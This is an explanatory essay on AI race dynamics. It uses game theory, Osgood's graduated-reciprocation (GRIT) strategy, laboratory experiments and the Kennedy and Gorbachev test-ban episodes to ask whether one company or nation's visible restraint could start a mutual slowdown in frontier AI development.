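# Can one side's restraint start a mutual AI slowdown? Graduated reciprocation and costly signals

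## Why would anyone in an AI race slow down first?

Unilateral slowing in artificial intelligence (AI) means that one company or nation slows its own frontier AI development without a prior agreement that others will do the same. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the work of building the next ones. Mutual slowing means that the main rivals have all slowed down, either by agreement or by matching each other's moves. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side in an arms race could start de-escalation alone by making small, announced concessions that invite a response. Whether anyone in AI has reason to try something similar depends partly on how close the rivals are in the race, and much more on what each believes about the others.

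### The rivals and the gaps between them

Perhaps eight companies matter most in the AI race. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI build frontier models in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China are among those closest behind. The top companies were close together in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Anthropic at 1,503 points, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494, OpenAI at 1,481, Alibaba at 1,449 and DeepSeek at 1,424. The scale works like chess ratings, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 times in 100, and to DeepSeek's about 61 times in 100.

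Chinese models probably still trail American ones, although Stanford HAI concludes that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found Moonshot's model significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K3 within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its index, but by December its successor trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Still,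 a half-year halt could use up most of a seven-month lead, and the American companies are closer to each other than that.

Many people at the top of these companies think the pace may soon be too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can understand or control. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing", their word for slowing capability gains without stopping them, but they did not ask any company to slow down. They want the option of a pause, though Peter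 Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The signers cite "intense competitive pressure" to explain why they don't simply begin slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same problem: AI might be safer if everyone slowed together, but a company or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", where "we" seems to mean more than OpenAI alone. American companies and policymakers fear that their own restraint would give China the lead. By Axios' estimate, about 40% of the stock market also now depends on the AI story.

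### Treaty, law or first move

Rivals could negotiate an agreement, like those in nuclear arms control, in which each side checks the other's compliance. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) asks why this is so hard. Altman, Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have all called AI a grave risk, but Grace doubts that they have put their talents into arranging a joint pause. She grants that China's leader would have to take part, and asks what prevents anyone from making an offer.

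A government could instead pass a law that binds every developer in its territory at once. Experts who spoke to Nolan thought the companies wanted something like this, with neutral rules and a third party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to it. But a national law does not bind developers abroad, so an American statute would not apply to Alibaba.

A major advantage of a treaty or a law is that nobody has to go first, but it must be agreed or passed before anyone slows down. A unilateral first move doesn't have to wait for either. One company or nation slows down where its rivals can see it and hopes for reciprocation, meaning that a rival responds by restraining itself too. Only this approach raises the question of who slows first. It also carries a distinct danger, because the first mover loses ground, and perhaps some influence over how others build AI, until a rival responds.

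### Two games and a threshold

Game theorists would describe the choice with one of two games. In both, each side either restrains itself or races, and each side's score for an outcome is higher the more it likes that outcome.

| One side | Its rival | Score in the prisoner's dilemma | Score in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains itself | Restrains itself | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains itself | 4 | 3 |
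| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| Restrains itself | Races | 0 | 0 |

The scores are for the side in the first column, and the rival's payoffs are symmetric. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing scores higher than restraint whether the rival holds back (4 to 3) or races (2 to 0). Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

The assurance game, which many writers call a stag hunt, is the prisoner's dilemma with the top two payoffs swapped, so matching a rival's restraint is worth more than exploiting it. Each side still does best to race if the other races, but now does best to hold back if the other holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by switching alone.

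So everything hangs on what the rival will do. Call a rival trustworthy if it prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side's restraint, and suppose that a trustworthy rival restrains itself while any other kind races. Let *t* be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. Then:

- restraint earns 4*t* + 0(1 − *t*) = 4*t* on average;
- racing earns 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*) = 2 + *t*.

Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4*t* ≥ 2 + *t*, or *t* ≥ 2/3, where *t* is the probability that the rival also holds back. A side that puts this probability at 60% should race, even though it likes mutual restraint best, because it expects 2.6 from racing and 2.4 from restraint. At 70% it should hold back, because it expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.7 from racing.

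The two-thirds threshold depends on these particular scores. If holding back alone scored 1.5 instead of 0, because the first step was small and gave up little, the threshold would drop to one third. If it scored −10, because falling behind meant permanent subjection, the threshold would rise to about 92%.

A signal can therefore change behaviour in the assurance game. Evidence that raises *t* from 0.6 to 0.7 makes a rational racer switch to restraint. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence changes nothing. If *t* is now just the chance that the rival holds back, restraint earns 3*t* and racing earns 2 + 2*t*. Racing is ahead by 2 − *t*, so it earns at least one point more even if the rival is certain to hold back.

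The calculation so far assumes that neither side sees the other's move before choosing. If one side moves first and visibly, a trustworthy rival will match that move. A side that opens by racing can then expect only 2, while one that opens with restraint still expects 4*t*. This lowers the value of *t* above which restraint is the better choice from two-thirds to one half. However, a rival with prisoner's-dilemma preferences will respond to visible restraint by racing, which gets it 4.

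Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both sides restrain themselves until one of them races, after which both race for good, and let *d* be the chance that another round follows. Steady restraint earns 3 a round. Racing first earns 4 once and 2 a round from then on. Restraint is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, so *d* must be at least one half. Signals are useful again here, because a side can use them to show that it is following this conditional strategy. But the sides must not know which round is the last. If they do, both will race in it, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each side must also be able to detect that the other has raced.

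### Which game is AI development?

Like most commentary, Axios assumes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The fullest formal treatment, the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), is more careful than its title suggests. It models two countries pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that skimps on precautions. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

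Accelerating alone thus raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*, and winning is worth *A* − *B* more than losing. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is greater, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game above. For example, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so any shared cost above 2 produces a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues do not claim to know the real values, but they find that in every version a country will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to, because the rival's acceleration already imposes *c* on both. They therefore emphasize verification and credible signals of restraint.

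They also doubt that a standard repeated game fits an AI race, because AGI would arrive once and end the game. In their repeated model, each round carries some chance that AGI arrives. While that chance is small, the returns from ordinary AI progress matter most. If those returns are higher when neither side accelerates, the threat of permanent acceleration can keep both at the baseline pace. As AGI gets closer, the final prize and the final risk outweigh everything else. This makes restraint harder to sustain for countries in a prisoner's dilemma, because the threat of future retaliation deters them less, but it strengthens the case for restraint for countries that believe *c* exceeds the gain.

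*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay of August 2026, gives a formula for how large the danger must be to remove the incentive to break a joint pause. Let *W* be the value of winning with an AI that its makers control, *D* the size of the loss if they lose control, and *q* the probability of that loss, with a joint pause worth zero. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, so the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at *q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, that threshold is 10%. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10%.

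The essay is a reply to people who think an agreement is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in 2024 that months of delay could leave a country permanently behind, so any arms-control equilibrium would be extremely unstable. The commentator Hunter Ash added that nuclear deterrence works because a victim can fire back, whereas nobody can retaliate against a rival whose obedient superintelligence is already running. Both arguments are about how terrible it is to lose, but the loser's payoff is not in the formula for the switch, so fear of losing cannot by itself produce a prisoner's dilemma. It can, however, raise the level of trust that restraint requires. In the −10 example that level was 92%, which may be as hard to overcome in practice as a true dilemma.

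In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they measure the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds. Both rivals race if the multiple is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds, both prefer a joint pause but fear pausing alone. When the rivals are unequal, a worse case can arise, in which the leader has good reason to pause and the laggard has good reason to sprint past. The model has only two players and a single move, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

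Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) goes further and questions whether racing benefits the racer at all, distinguishing what people are doing from what would benefit them. Cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a neighbour's horse is a poor reason to want a bigger one. An earlier essay, Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), gives a numerical example. Building lowers a side's payoff by 1, a lone builder who survives takes 10 from the other side, and any building brings a 50% chance that everyone loses 10. Building alone then yields −1 on average, against 0 if nobody builds, and each side does best to copy the other.

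Grace also describes a case in which a side should go as slowly as possible even though its opponent is racing at full speed. In this case, uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, but half of one side's safety work also protects the other, and that protection is worth more than the lost chance of winning. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a reckless rival would use the safety research. Grace calls the models flawed and claims only that the right speed is far from obvious, which seems fair. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defends the broader conclusion in prose, arguing that advocates of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

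None of this establishes what the actual rivals want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warn that the United States could provoke the contest it fears. An anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) makes the related point that talk of an arms race can be self-fulfilling. This can happen in the assurance game, where believing that a rival will race is reason enough to race. Mutual racing is therefore stable in both games, so watching companies and governments race cannot settle which one they are in. The games differ only in how a rival responds when somebody holds back.

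## How does Osgood's strategy of graduated reciprocation work?

Osgood wanted a way for a frightened government to find out how a rival would respond to restraint without taking an unacceptable risk. He set out his method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. The side that starts announces concessions, carries them out whether or not its rival responds, and makes larger ones if the rival responds in kind. Another psychologist, Svenn Lindskold, restated the rules in the 1970s and tested them in laboratory games.

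### Why offers to negotiate fail

In a talk to a Harvard disarmament group, Osgood said that every move in the Cold War produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image" (The Harvard Crimson, *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, 1961). One side builds missiles because it is afraid. The other sees the missiles but not the fear, concludes that it faces an aggressor, and builds its own. Scholars call this a security dilemma. *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998) quotes the historian Arthur Schlesinger's version, in which each side acted on principles it cherished and so convinced the other that it was planning to attack.

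An offer to negotiate meets the same suspicion, because a government that believes it faces an aggressor will see the offer as propaganda or a trick. If talks do begin, each side has reason to wait and press the other to concede first. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), which quotes Osgood's rules at length, calls this a "two-nation waiting game".

Osgood found some hope in how quickly each side copied the other. If hostile acts drew hostile replies so reliably, friendly acts might draw friendly ones, and the result would be "an arms race in reverse". *Unilateral Initiatives*, by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, quotes Mulford Sibley making a similar point. Sibley pointed out that governments had created the arms race through unilateral acts, not international agreement, so the crucial question was whether unilateral acts could work as well for peace.

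A simple model gives some idea of how far one side could get alone. Bartos and Wehr, in *Escalation and Deescalation*, borrow equations that Lewis Fry Richardson devised for arms races. Let *P* and *O* be the levels of coercion that the two sides use. Each side's level changes at a rate that depends on its readiness to reciprocate (*r*), its readiness to calm down by itself (*u*) and its underlying hostility (*h*):

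- d*P*/d*t* = *rO* − *uP* + *h*
- d*O*/d*t* = *rP* − *uO* + *h*

If *u* is greater than *r*, both sides settle at *h*/(*u* − *r*). With Bartos and Wehr's illustrative values (*r* = 0.3, *u* = 0.8, *h* = 5), that level is 10.

If one side drops its own hostility to zero and the other does not, the equations give about 2.7 for the first side and about 7.3 for its rival. The rival has come down by more than a quarter because it reciprocates, even though its own hostility has not changed. But the first side is now much more exposed than its rival, and neither will reach zero until the rival's hostility goes as well. Restraint therefore has to change what the rival believes, and most of Osgood's rules serve that purpose. But when Bartos and Wehr give one side a strong tendency to escalate by itself (*u* = −1), both sides escalate without end, however conciliatory the other one is.

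### The rules and the reasons for them

A side that follows GRIT announces the whole policy before it concedes anything, because a rival can put a lone concession down to weakness, a shortage of money or a technical failure. *Costly Signals*, a discussion of Russia and Ukraine from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that the other side may take an unexplained step for weakness and exploit it. If the first side has already said that it will take several steps to reduce tension, its rival can use each step to check whether it meant what it said.

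It then announces each step in advance and carries it out on schedule. Osgood thought that rivals would misunderstand words until deeds made them clear, so the strategy relies on a growing record of kept promises. If a side announces a step and then waits to see what its rival does, it has only made another offer. Osgood wanted the kind, place and time of each step to be unpredictable until the public announcement, but *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, recommends talking privately to the rival first, so that it is less likely to dismiss the step as a propaganda stunt.

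Each announcement invites the rival to respond but doesn't demand it. A demand gives the rival a reason to refuse, since complying would look like giving in, and it reopens the haggling that GRIT is meant to avoid. A voluntary response is also better evidence of what the rival wants. Osgood asked only for reciprocation "in some form", which leaves the rival free to choose a concession that suits it. Bidgood and Revill see this as an advantage of parallel unilateral steps, because states with different forces can each tailor their own steps.

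The steps also have to be verifiable, because a concession that the rival cannot check gives it little reason to change its mind. Verification is harder without a treaty, since unilateral measures typically come with no agreed inspections and rivals must rely on satellites and other means of their own. Bidgood and Revill describe a partial remedy, "demonstrative verification", in which the side that took the step tries to show that it did. They advise doing this publicly even if the rival neither reciprocates nor believes it.

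Osgood then asked the first side to be patient and continue for "a considerable time period", even if it gets no immediate response and even if tension rises somewhere else. A suspicious rival needs time to notice a step, check it and argue about it internally. A single friendly act may also fail to convince the rival, since a deceiver could easily do the same. The rule does not specify how long is long enough, which is a problem because a hostile rival can use every extra week.

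Osgood's strategy lets one side move first without disarming on trust. In a later version, which Wagner (1991) summarises in *Processes for Impasse Resolution*, the first side keeps a strong military capability, and each of its moves is too small for the other side to exploit. Osgood seems to have worried more about exploitation as time went on. Bidgood notes in *Just GRIT and Bear It* (2021) that Osgood's ten criteria of 1980 put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

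This rule transfers least well to AI. A nuclear power that withdraws from a few foreign bases, one of Osgood's examples, can still destroy an attacker. A company that slows down can keep its chips, code and staff ready and return to full speed, but it cannot get back the weeks it gave up. And if Hunter Ash is right that nobody can retaliate against a rival whose obedient superintelligence is already running, the threat to resume would no longer deter that rival when it matters most. An AI company therefore has to protect itself mainly by keeping each step small.

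If the rival exploits a concession, the first side responds in proportion and then resumes the programme. In Wagner's summary, it resists firmly enough to restore the status quo. A weaker response would teach the rival that exploitation pays, while a stronger one would confirm its earlier view of the first side as an aggressor and undo the work of the previous steps. The laboratory version of GRIT in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (Lindskold and Collins, 1978) kept this element, combining a general statement of intent and specific announcements with some retaliation against exploitation.

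The steps should vary in kind and place. Osgood lists cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal initiatives as well as military ones. Spreading them out keeps the first side from conceding so much in one area that it becomes weak there. It also gives the rival more chances to find a step it can match, and a pattern across several fields is harder to dismiss as a trick.

Finally, the steps grow only if the rival responds. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn writes that each step should be small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, yet large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. If the rival doesn't respond, the first side can reverse its step without major loss. Bidgood and Revill, by contrast, think that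 costly steps that are hard to reverse are more likely to bring reciprocation. A first mover cannot fully follow both recommendations, because whatever makes a step easy to undo also makes it easy to fake.

Bidgood borrows a serious objection to making the concessions larger over time from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler. GRIT has no way to ensure that a rival who behaves well over small things will do so over large ones, and the temptation to cheat increases with every round.

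Let *t* again be the probability that the rival is trustworthy, and start it at an invented figure of 50%. Suppose, also for illustration, that a trustworthy rival matches a small step 80% of the time and an exploitative one 60% of the time, because matching gives up little and keeps the concessions coming. If each match is independent evidence, one match raises *t* to 57%, two raise it to 64% and three to 70%. Only the third gets past the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game described earlier. If the step is so large that an exploitative rival would match it only 20% of the time, while a trustworthy one still would 80% of the time, a single match raises *t* from 50% to 80%. Large steps are much better tests, but the side taking them loses more if the rival doesn't match them. Starting with small steps and enlarging them is a reasonable compromise, although it doesn't solve Wheeler's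 problem, because a patient enough cheat can match every step except the last.

### One misread step

GRIT resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won a tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play 200-move prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Each game began with no earlier moves to copy, but rivals who are already racing will keep racing if each copies the other. Bartos and Wehr compare this to a Sicilian vendetta, which continues until somebody takes a first step towards reconciliation, and GRIT is largely a set of instructions for taking that step.

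The strategies also produce different results after a mistake. Suppose A and B are both holding back, and in round 2 B wrongly concludes that A has raced. After that, both see each other's moves correctly. The table shows who races next.

| Strategies | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play tit-for-tat | B | A | B | A |
| Both play generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one time in three | B (67% chance) | A (44%) | B (30%) | A (20%) |
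| A plays tit-for-tat, B plays tit-for-two-tats | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| A follows GRIT, B plays tit-for-tat | B | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

With plain tit-for-tat, this one mistake leads to endless retaliation, even though both players were willing to cooperate. B punishes an offence that never happened, A punishes the punishment, and so on. Using the prisoner's dilemma scores from earlier, each side alternates between 4 and 0, for an average of 2 a round, the same as if both raced all the time.

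Generous tit-for-tat deals with this by forgiving at random. If each side ignores one apparent offence in three, the echo lasts for two acts of racing on average. Tit-for-two-tats responds only to two offences in a row, so it ignores a single mistake. Wagner reports that it would have beaten tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournament, though nobody had entered it.

In the GRIT row, A takes a loss in round 3 but still carries out its next announced step, and B, who copies A, returns to restraint. Because A announced its round 2 move in advance, it can also show B evidence that it followed through, which a silent strategy doesn't allow. In Lindskold and Collins's comparison, GRIT produced more cooperation than a tit-for-tat player that had no verbal communication. But if A mistakes B's round 3 move for exploitation and answers in proportion, B will copy that answer and the echo will resume.

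GRIT can be more patient than tit-for-tat largely because its first steps are so small. Against a rival that always races, tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first round and 2 in each round after that, so its opening act of restraint loses it 2 points compared with racing from the start. Four unanswered acts of full restraint would lose 8 points. If each act is only a tenth as large and loses a tenth as much, all four together lose 0.8 points.

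### How it differs from bargaining

In ordinary bargaining, both sides start by asking for more than they expect to get, then trade concessions until they meet. Making a concession without getting one in return therefore looks foolish, and Wagner's survey of negotiation research contains good reasons to think so. One is "tracking", in which a bargainer becomes less conciliatory when its opponent becomes more so. Another is the toughness dilemma, in which a tough bargainer is less likely to reach an agreement but gets better terms when it does.

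A side that follows GRIT takes the early steps without requiring anything in return, but takes larger ones only if the rival reciprocates. This limits how much a tough opponent can gain by waiting. The two sides also don't need to agree on terms first. Osgood wrote that GRIT is "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following. He expected formal agreements to come later, when there was enough trust to negotiate them.

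Later phases might not follow, and the success of the first could be part of the reason. The negotiation theorist William Zartman argued that enemies settle when they reach a "hurting stalemate", a deadlock that neither can bear. Wagner observes that if de-escalation makes the deadlock more tolerable, a settlement becomes less urgent. An AI company's modest slowdown could similarly reduce the pressure on governments to agree on anything stronger.

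### An invented example with two AI companies

In this invented example, Company A is eight weeks ahead of Company B. On 1 March, A announces that it will take several steps over the next six months to slow its frontier development. It will take each step whether or not B responds, though it invites B to respond in any way it likes. A also says that it will keep its computing capacity ready and can return to full speed within days.

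A starts with a two-week delay to its next large training run, the weeks-long computation that produces a new model. It announces the dates, and an outside auditor with access to its computers confirms that nothing ran. B does nothing because its executives have heard that A's new chips arrived late and assume that A is presenting a supply problem as a sacrifice.

Under tit-for-tat, A would now return to full speed. Instead it announces a second step of a different kind. For 30 days, none of its AI systems will work on designing their successors, which sets A back about a week. This step is smaller than the first because B has done nothing to earn a larger one. It is also harder to attribute to late chips. After ten days, B announces its own 30-day halt and lets in the same auditor.

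A then takes a larger step, as Osgood recommended, and delays another training run by three weeks. B praises the decision but has not matched it when the delay ends on schedule.

A has now given up six weeks and B has given up one, so A's lead has shrunk from eight weeks to three. In return, A has learned that B will match a one-week step under inspection, which is useful but doesn't show that B would match a three-month one. A's next step should probably be no larger than the one B matched, and A needs to have decided beforehand how much of its lead it is willing to give up. If B had used the three weeks to bring forward a large training run, the proportionate response would have been for A to start its own delayed run early, say why, and announce the next small step.

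Osgood designed GRIT for two superpowers, but the AI race has more than two competitors. A third company, C, which the example leaves out, may gain on both A and B without making or breaking a promise. A can't retaliate against C alone, because returning to full speed threatens B just as much, even if B has kept its word.

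## Has graduated reciprocation worked before?

GRIT has a fairly good record in laboratory games and a mixed one between governments. In the two best-known historical cases, John F. Kennedy's in 1963 and Mikhail Gorbachev's in the late 1980s, one side moved first and arms agreements followed, but it is much less clear whether the first move caused them.

### Laboratory games

Most of the experiments use a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A volunteer plays against a script presented as another person, and the experimenter counts how often the volunteer cooperates with each script.

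In an early test, "Inducing Trust" (1968), Marc Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick turned the game into a miniature arms race. They compared two kinds of opponent, one who matched the volunteer's moves and one who was more conciliatory. Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, made the same comparison in a game where players could also ask to inspect each other's weapons or launch a surprise attack. Matching and conciliation both moved volunteers markedly towards disarmament. This is good evidence that one side's restraint can lead the other to show restraint, but not that Osgood's approach works better than tit-for-tat. Volunteers behaved worse when they faced each other instead of a script. Some used the inspections to deceive, and some attacked first out of fear even when the attack had almost no chance of success.

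Lindskold's results were more favourable to GRIT. In the 1978 experiment by Lindskold and Collins, 32 individuals and 32 groups each played 30 rounds against one of four scripts. GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, a competitive script with deceitful announcements, or a script that cooperated half the time. It worked as well on groups as on individuals, which is encouraging because groups are often less conciliatory. But in the last ten rounds all four scripts cooperated every time without announcing anything, and by the end GRIT's advantage had disappeared. GRIT may therefore bring cooperation sooner but not increase it in the long run.

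The next experiment addressed the first mover's main worry, that the other side will exploit its restraint. *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979) had 96 people choose before, after or at the same time as the scripted player. Those who chose second could see that the script had cooperated and exploit it at no risk in that round. Even so, they cooperated more with GRIT than with a script that cooperated half the time. This time GRIT's advantage lasted through the final ten rounds, when both scripts always cooperated and neither retaliated.

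It is hard to tell from these two experiments which part of GRIT made it succeed. The tit-for-tat player in the first was silent, so GRIT may have done better only because it involved talking. A 1971 experiment by the psychologist Warner Wilson, described in *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010), suggests that the talking matters. Wilson expected tit-for-tat players to get stuck in mutual retaliation, so he wrote two scripts that returned to cooperation after two or three rounds of it, whatever the other side was doing. Teams of students cooperated less with both of these than with plain tit-for-tat, or even with a harsher script that answered each offence with two. Wilson's conciliatory moves were much like GRIT's first steps, except that nobody announced or explained them.

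Lindskold's 1978 review of the research found strong support for GRIT's rules. A later review by Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes, in *Influence Strategies*, is more cautious and probably more useful, because it separates the rules that experimenters had tested from those that only seemed sensible.

| Rule | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| Explain that the step is meant to start mutual cooperation | People reciprocate more |
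| Keep the strength to retaliate | People reciprocate most when the first mover is stronger than they are, and least when it is weaker |
| Answer exploitation in proportion | Penalties work best when they match the offence exactly |
| Start without requiring anything in return | A run of unconditional cooperation makes later tit-for-tat more effective, but there is little evidence on a long series of separate steps |
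| Vary the kind of step | Little evidence |
| Invite a response to each step | Little evidence |
| Enlarge the steps as the rival responds | Little evidence, since most games have only two fixed moves |

Pruitt and colleagues also report that people reciprocate generosity more when the giver sacrifices more, so a strategy that begins with small steps may draw a weaker response. Reciprocity works best on people who simply want a high score for themselves. It has little effect on competitive people, who want to outscore their opponent and so have little interest in mutual cooperation.

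None of these games lasted for months, and nobody playing them had a general or a board of directors to persuade.

### Kennedy in 1963

On 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. He also asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. The Soviet press printed the speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed it. Within two weeks the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, and in October Kennedy approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

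In his article *The Kennedy Experiment* (1970, first published in 1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world test of the idea that one side's gestures can reduce tension enough for negotiations to succeed. The order of events fits the idea well. Kennedy's first step was small and public, the Soviet replies came quickly and took several forms, and the formal agreements came afterwards, as Osgood had said they should.

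The United States also gave up very little by suspending atmospheric tests, since it had finished a large series of them in 1962 and could still test underground. A suspicious Soviet official could easily have dismissed the suspension, so the Soviet leaders probably had other reasons to respond.

One was fear, because the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to nuclear war less than eight months earlier. Pruitt and colleagues use 1963 as an example of unilateral steps working when both sides are in a "hurting stalemate", though they call the evidence for this anecdotal. If the crisis had already convinced Khrushchev that the rivalry was too dangerous, Kennedy's speech may have given him an occasion to act without changing his mind.

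Private bargaining is an even more direct explanation for the treaty. Kennedy and Khrushchev had been writing to each other about a test ban for months, and Kennedy announced in the same speech that they and the British prime minister had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow. The main obstacle had been inspection. According to *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), negotiations on underground tests failed in 1962 because Kennedy wanted at least five or six on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. The 1963 treaty avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests.

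The speech may still have helped both leaders win support for a deal at home. However, the relaxation of tensions did not slow the arms race much. Both countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground and building missiles through the rest of the 1960s. Rivals can therefore become friendlier without either of them slowing down.

### Gorbachev from 1985 to 1988

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and said testing would resume after the end of the year if the United States did not stop too. This was a conditional pause, a halt that one side will end if its rivals do not match it by a deadline. Osgood advised against such deadlines. Gorbachev let his pass and continued the moratorium until February 1987, although the United States kept testing.

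The physicist Frank von Hippel, who worked with Gorbachev's advisers and so is not a neutral witness, recalls that the Reagan administration dismissed the moratorium. Officials said the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and had no immediate need for more, and suggested that they might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site in Kazakhstan.

Gorbachev's adviser Yevgeny Velikhov responded to the second charge by inviting foreigners to check. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, quickly raised $1 million, and by July 1986 American seismologists were in Kazakhstan with portable instruments. They recorded earthquakes but no tests. Hardliners in the Politburo objected to letting foreigners in. By Velikhov's account, Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project, and Velikhov told him the Americans were already there.

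The inspections did not change the administration's policy, because suspicion had never been its main reason for refusing. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say it opposed a test ban because it wanted to develop new types of nuclear weapons. They contrast this with 1958, when Khrushchev announced a moratorium and President Eisenhower joined it five months later. That pause lasted until 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. Two American governments with different aims therefore responded in opposite ways to the same kind of first move. In terms of the games described earlier, better evidence of Soviet restraint could not persuade a side that preferred testing whatever the Soviets did.

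Congress was easier to persuade. Representative Ed Markey held up the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House, and supporters of a test ban used the monitoring to press for an American moratorium. In October 1992, more than seven years after Gorbachev's first step, Congress passed an amendment that phased out American tests so long as other countries did not test. Gorbachev's moratorium had long lapsed by then and the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the causal link between his moratorium and the amendment is plausible but not very direct.

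Gorbachev took larger steps in December 1988, when he told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. Von Hippel credits the tank cuts with breaking an impasse and laying the basis for the 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe.

Political scientist Alan Collins, who wrote *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War*, thinks Gorbachev was using something like Osgood's strategy, perhaps without knowing it. But in *Reply*, Collins (1999) also argues that the Reagan administration was "pocketing the concessions" and believed its own toughness had produced them. In early 1989, the new Bush administration was still offering only "status quo plus". West Germany responded more warmly, and Collins gives some of the credit to unofficial meetings between scientists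 from both sides.

Jason Ralph offers a more charitable explanation in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999), the critique Collins was replying to. Ralph accepts that GRIT played a role in ending the military conflict but suggests that American officials doubted whether Gorbachev could carry out his promises, or even stay in office. On this view, they held back because a successor might reverse everything. Collins asks for evidence that officials who thought this way had much influence.

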